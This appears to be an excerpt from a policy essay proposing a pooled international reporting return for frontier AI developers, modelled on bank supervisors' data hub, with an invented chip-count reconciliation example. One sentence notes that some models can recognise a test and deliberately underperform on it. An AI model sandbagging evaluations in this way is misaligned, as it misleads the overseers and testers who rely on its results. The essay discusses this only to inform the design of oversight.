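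Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) takes nuclear regulation as its model, but its proposal comes closer to a pooled return. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports on how much the centres' chips were being used, and inspectors would check those reports. An international agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a paper on AI models, cites agreements between British and European bank supervisors.

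No published proposal for AI appears to use the hub itself as a model. The comparison below therefore rests on evidence from banks, and nobody has tried it on AI developers.

### What only a pool could reveal

Bank supervisors had to pool their data to find totals such as the 54 claimed from insurer X. Some facts about AI also have to be found by pooling data. Mehta suggests looking for links between developers, such as the same training data, cloud supplier or outside software, and for the same problem appearing at several companies.

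Suppose three developers in three countries each discover, within two weeks, that the same jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) works on their models. If each developer reports only to its own government, each government learns of a fault at one company. Anyone who read all three reports would suspect a weakness that many models share, and could warn a fourth developer before criminals tried the jailbreak on that developer's models.

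Other facts don't need to be pooled. If a government wants to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can test that model. Sharing the result may warn other countries or save them work, but combining it with results for other models reveals little more about that model. A pooled return should therefore concentrate on common weaknesses, common suppliers and total computing power, and leave most details of individual models to national authorities.

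Mehta concedes that nobody can yet measure links between AI developers the way regulators measure links between banks, an ability that took decades of reporting to develop. The first returns would probably be crude.

### Who would report, and what

The hub takes data on a small number of very large banks from states that choose to join. This made the hub easier to start, but its membership seems to have stayed small. Tracy (2016) reports in *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation* that authorities from 11 jurisdictions had signed the hub's Multilateral Framework by May 2016. Hsu also counted 11 jurisdictions in 2023, although they may not be the same 11.

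A small start would suit AI as well, since Belfield expected international rules to concern only five to ten companies. But the list of developers would need revising more often than the list of banks. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million to match in four years. A threshold based only on computing power would miss the companies that could then afford to match it, so members should also add companies whose models show certain dangerous abilities in tests.

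Unlike the bank model, an AI pool should also collect returns from suppliers. Insurer X sends nothing to the hub, so the hub cannot check what the banks report about X. Many developers rent chips from cloud suppliers, companies that run data centres and sell computing power. If those suppliers also reported, members could compare their returns with the developers' returns.

The FSB began its return with figures that banks already produced and added harder ones later. The early data arrived within months of the target date, but the first detailed American balance sheets came about five years late. The IMF later recorded that reporting of these balance sheets had started in all jurisdictions. Starting with existing figures makes at least as much sense for AI, where many of the measurements are new. A first return could have five parts.

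| Item | What to report | When | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hours of chip use, by type of chip and supplier | Quarterly | Cloud suppliers and data centres |
| Large training runs | Planned and actual number of operations | Before and after each run | Data centres' usage records |
| Safety tests | Questions or tasks used, settings, testers' access and raw results | Before internal use and before release | A second tester with access to the model |
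| Serious incidents | Type, date of discovery and models affected | Within days, with corrections later | Sometimes customers or other developers |
| Main suppliers | The largest suppliers of computing power, data and software tools | Yearly | The suppliers |

The return leaves out model weights, training methods and customers' data. Members don't need these for any of the comparisons, and they would do the most damage if leaked. Test questions and detailed results can also be sensitive, so the home authority could keep the full record and send the hub a summary.

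In 2011 the FSB asked banks what it would cost to report on ten extra counterparties chosen by the authorities. An AI return could use the same idea. If officials discovered a security flaw at a software company, they could ask every developer whether it used that company's products, even if the company was too small to be among any developer's main suppliers.

### Raw figures instead of scores

The banks wanted common definitions early. Wright told the FSB in 2011 that standardising data should be a priority. The common data template achieved much of this, though disputes over matters such as guarantees continued for years. Common definitions would be even more important for AI, because AI companies have no long-established accounting rules to rely on.

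Mehta's risk score shows the difficulty. It multiplies three numbers:

risk score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the computing power used to train the model. Autonomy is how freely the model can act, and reach is how many systems and users it can affect. Both are rated from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has a training compute of 100 in some agreed unit. One evaluator rates its autonomy at 0.5 and its reach at 0.4, and multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 20. Another rates them at 0.8 and 0.6, which gives 48. The second evaluator's score makes the same model look more than twice as risky, so adding such scores across countries would produce a meaningless total.

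Banks have exploited similar freedom by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. The Basel Committee responded with a floor, under which a bank's risk-weighted assets, calculated with its own models, cannot fall below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. Mehta suggests standard tables for rating autonomy and reach, and suggests that companies publish both their own score and the standard one.

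A pool could avoid much of this argument by collecting the facts behind the scores. Mehta also proposes measuring testing by adding up testers' hours, with more weight for testers who are independent and have fuller access. Mehta's illustrative weights are 1 for full access to the model's internal workings and 0.2 for an ordinary customer's access, so 100 hours of the first count as much as 500 hours of the second if the testers are equally independent. But the two kinds of testing could find very different faults. If the return gives the hours for each kind of access separately, members can apply their own weights and change them later.

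### How often to report

When the hub took over the lists of top exposures in 2013, the largest banks were reporting them weekly. By 2023 the hub was working with monthly and quarterly data. Less frequent reporting saved work and allowed more checks, but made the data less useful in a fast crisis. An AI pool would do better with a different timetable for each item. Quarterly figures should be enough for a developer's stock of chips, which usually changes over months because data centres take time to build and power. A quarterly report on a new jailbreak would be almost worthless, because jailbreaks can spread within hours.

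Mehta expects important changes in AI abilities to take weeks to a few quarters, compared with several years for a typical credit cycle. A developer should therefore report test results when it starts to use a model internally, not on a fixed date. By the time the next quarterly return was due, the developer might already be using the model to help build its successor.

To prevent window dressing, quantities such as chips in use should be totals for the whole quarter.

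### Who would hold and read the data

The BIS was well suited to host the bank data because it already compiled banking statistics and belonged to central banks, many of which also supervised banks. No institution is as well suited to host data on AI developers. Britain coordinates the international network of testing institutes, but the network has no public arrangements for handling companies' secrets. The BIS knows how to protect confidential data, but its main work is far from AI and its owners are central banks. Ho and colleagues left open whether new or existing institutions should take on international tasks of this kind.

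A small group of allies could begin without solving this problem. The New York Fed compiled the Top 20 lists for other supervisors for more than four years before the hub took over, and one country's AI institute could do the same for its allies. A group that included both the United States and China would need a host outside both countries' control, since neither is likely to send its companies' figures to an agency of the other.

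The hub gives data that names individual banks only to authorities that contribute, and combined reports for international institutions need every home authority's approval. According to Tracy, the hub could answer ad hoc requests only after the home authorities had consented in writing. The main reason for these rules is that members with their own data in the pool have something to lose from a leak, which would also be true for AI.

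Totals would protect AI developers less well than banks, because there are so few developers. If a country has only one developer, the national total is that company's figure. An AI pool might have to give outsiders only totals for all members combined.

Urgent warnings need a different rule. If every member had to approve a warning about a shared jailbreak, one government could delay it to protect its own company. Members could agree in advance on a short standard warning that the host may send to any country immediately, without naming the developer or explaining how the jailbreak works.

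### Checking a return and acting on it

Home authorities check banks' data first, and the hub then looks for further errors. This order makes sense because home authorities know the banks and have legal power over them. A presentation by Oung on plans for the hub listed "aggregation and reconciliation" among its tasks, which suggests that the planners hoped to compare banks' returns with each other. But a diagram in Tracy's slides shows exposures at market value and funding at nominal value, so the exposure one bank reports to another could differ from the funding the other bank reports, even if both are correct. In an AI pool, developers and suppliers should have to report in the same unit from the start.

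Home supervisors enforce the reporting rules for banks, mostly through letters and reviews, and many faults in the returns have persisted. Governments would probably insist on handling enforcement at home for AI too, but they could agree on minimum steps. A developer that promptly reported its own mistake would only have to correct it. If questions remained open after, say, 30 days, the home authority would order an independent review, and then inspect or fine the company. The host would tell all members which figures were still in doubt, so that a slow authority would at least face questions from the others.

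An accurate return may reveal a problem, but the Credit Suisse case showed that early warning is not enough. Mehta wants specialist teams to agree in advance on immediate measures, such as cutting a dangerous model off from other computers. Advance planning may matter more for AI than for banks, because a central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but nobody has a comparable way to recall a harmful system that has already spread.

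### The case of the 150,000 chips

In an invented example of the two-sided check, developers P, Q and R are based in three different countries and rent all their chips from cloud suppliers abroad. Each developer declares how many chips it had in use on 30 June, and the suppliers report how many of their chips were serving each developer that day.

| | Developer declares | Suppliers report | Gap |
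|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400,000 | 430,000 | 30,000 |
| Q | 300,000 | 350,000 | 50,000 |
| R | 200,000 | 270,000 | 70,000 |
| **Total** | **900,000** | **1,050,000** | **150,000** |

R's home government receives only R's figure of 200,000 and has no reason to doubt it. The suppliers' governments know that 270,000 chips are serving R, but not what R has declared. Someone has to compare the two figures to find the discrepancy.

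The gap may look like evidence of a secret project, but any one of four explanations could account for all of it.

| Explanation | What happened | Chips the developers were really using | What would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting | Suppliers counted 150,000 chips that the developers had reserved but left idle or rented on to others | 900,000 | Separate figures for chips reserved, running and rented on |
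| Timing | Suppliers counted on 15 July, after adding 150,000 chips | 900,000 | The same reporting period for both sides, with use measured in chip-hours |
| Double counting | One company owned 150,000 of the chips and another rented them to the developers, and both reported them | 900,000 | A rule that only the company with the developer's contract reports, and an identity number for each chip |
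| Concealment | The developers left out 150,000 chips that were training an undeclared model | 1,050,000 | No definition is enough; inspectors need evidence from the data centres |

The developers have given a false figure only in the last case. In the other three, both sides may have answered honestly because the form did not say exactly what to count.

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. If 150,000 extra chips start work on the last day of a 90-day quarter, a count on that day rises 17 percent, from 900,000 to 1,050,000. The quarter's chip-hours rise by less than 0.2 percent, because the new chips worked for only one day. Small differences in reporting dates therefore have little effect on a chip-hour figure, and a developer can't reduce it much by switching chips off for a day.

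The return should also list each type of chip separately, since a new chip may do several times as much work as an old one. The host can then convert all the figures with one published table. If each company did its own conversion, differences in method would create new discrepancies between their figures.

Suppose both sides report again under the better definitions, and the four explanations turn out to be mixed.

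| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Original gap | 150,000 |
| Reserved but idle, or rented on to others | −60,000 |
| Added after 30 June | −40,000 |
| Reported by two suppliers | −35,000 |
| **Still unexplained** | **15,000** |

The remainder is only 1.4 percent of the suppliers' original total, and an ordinary mistake could easily explain it. It is still worth pursuing. Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for giving a training run extra scrutiny. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 15,000 chips would need

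10²⁶ ÷ (15,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 193 days. All 150,000 would have needed 19 days. Better definitions have therefore reduced the largest run that could be hidden in the gap, but have not ruled one out.

The next step is to find out whose chips they are. If the 15,000 are spread evenly over the three developers and disappear next quarter, small errors are the most likely cause. If all of them belong to R and the gap persists, R's home authority should ask for the data centre's records. Belfield describes a further check, in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run.

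Employees may know more than any of these records show. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, not to be confused with the bank in Basel) proposed reporting rules for advanced models and large computing clusters, the think tank IAPS recommended that company staff and outsiders also be able to report voluntarily, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. An engineer could then tell R's home authority which data centre to inspect first.

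Matching figures would not prove that both sides were honest, because R and its supplier could both have left out the same 70,000 chips. Some developers own their data centres, so they would be confirming their own figures. For them, the best outside evidence might be chip makers' sales records. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip its own number, and this would make those records easier to use.

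The example also overstates how much governments need a pool today. Most frontier developers and the largest cloud suppliers are American, so the United States could do much of this matching alone if it required both to report. Pooling is most useful when a developer and its supplier answer to different governments, or when other countries want assurance that the American figures are right.

### Objections to the precedent

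Governments licensed and inspected banks long before they pooled data on them. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest American banks. So when the hub queried a figure, a home supervisor could demand an explanation from a bank it already knew well. Most governments have no such power over AI developers. Mehta acknowledges that the American agencies suggested as hosts for the clearing house have no legal mandate to demand incident reports or enforce the scheme.

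This objection is largely right, so a pool cannot make up for weak national supervision. A company that reports voluntarily can stop when the questions become uncomfortable. But governments can agree on definitions before every national system is complete. Banks complained for years about filing similar figures under different rules, and countries that write their AI returns separately will create the same problem. A voluntary trial, which Mehta favours as a first step, could reveal bad definitions early, though it would reveal little about companies that stayed away.

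A second difficulty is that many figures an AI developer reports can't be checked against another party's records. A loan appears in the books of both the lender and the borrower, but nobody besides the developer has a record of how safe its model is. Mehta points out that there is no accounting identity for AI capabilities that an auditor could check, and considers the worry that scores and ratios might give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are.

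How far members could check a figure depends on the item. When a developer rents computing power, the provider is a counterparty whose figure can be matched against the developer's. A test result has no counterparty, but a second tester can repeat the test, which is impossible with last year's loan losses. Some models can recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, however, so two testers may get the same wrong answer. For other items, such as a near miss that only a developer's staff saw, members would have to rely on the company's word. The pool could label every figure as matched, repeated or unconfirmed, so that readers would not give them all the same weight. Bank data also include many unconfirmed figures, and supervisors still find them worth collecting.

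The third objection is that most countries would face the risks without seeing the results if the pool copied the hub's rule that only contributors get access.

Collecting data from suppliers would help here, because a state without a frontier developer could still qualify through its data centres or chip makers. In the chip example, the suppliers' governments hold half the evidence, so the developers' home states have a reason to admit them. These members would have as much to lose from a leak as the others. Countries with neither developers nor suppliers would still depend on warnings and combined figures. That is more than small host countries get from the hub, but much less than full access. Mehta doubts all countries will ever take part, but thinks agreement on basic standards between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to stop companies from moving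 to escape the rules.

Rivalry between governments is the hardest problem. A government might approve a false return to protect its leading company, or use other countries' returns to learn how far behind those countries' companies are. Bank supervisors face milder versions of both temptations, yet China probably still stays out of the hub. Ho and colleagues thought it would be "highly difficult" to monitor compliance adequately across major geopolitical divides. Mehta warns that a government could also use safety reports to pressure its own developers or force them to help its intelligence services.

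The two-sided check makes shielding harder, since a government that approves R's false figure can't control what suppliers in other countries report. The check doesn't help if the developer, its suppliers and its data centres are all in one country, as they could be in the United States or China. Limits on what members may do with the data, which Mehta recommends writing into law, would protect companies from their own governments better than from foreign ones, because a treaty can't stop a rival government from knowing how many chips a company has once it has seen the data.

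Allies could therefore share the full return among themselves, while rivals exchanged much less. Ho and colleagues suggested that major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. A warning about a jailbreak that works on both American and Chinese models would serve that interest without revealing either side's computing power.
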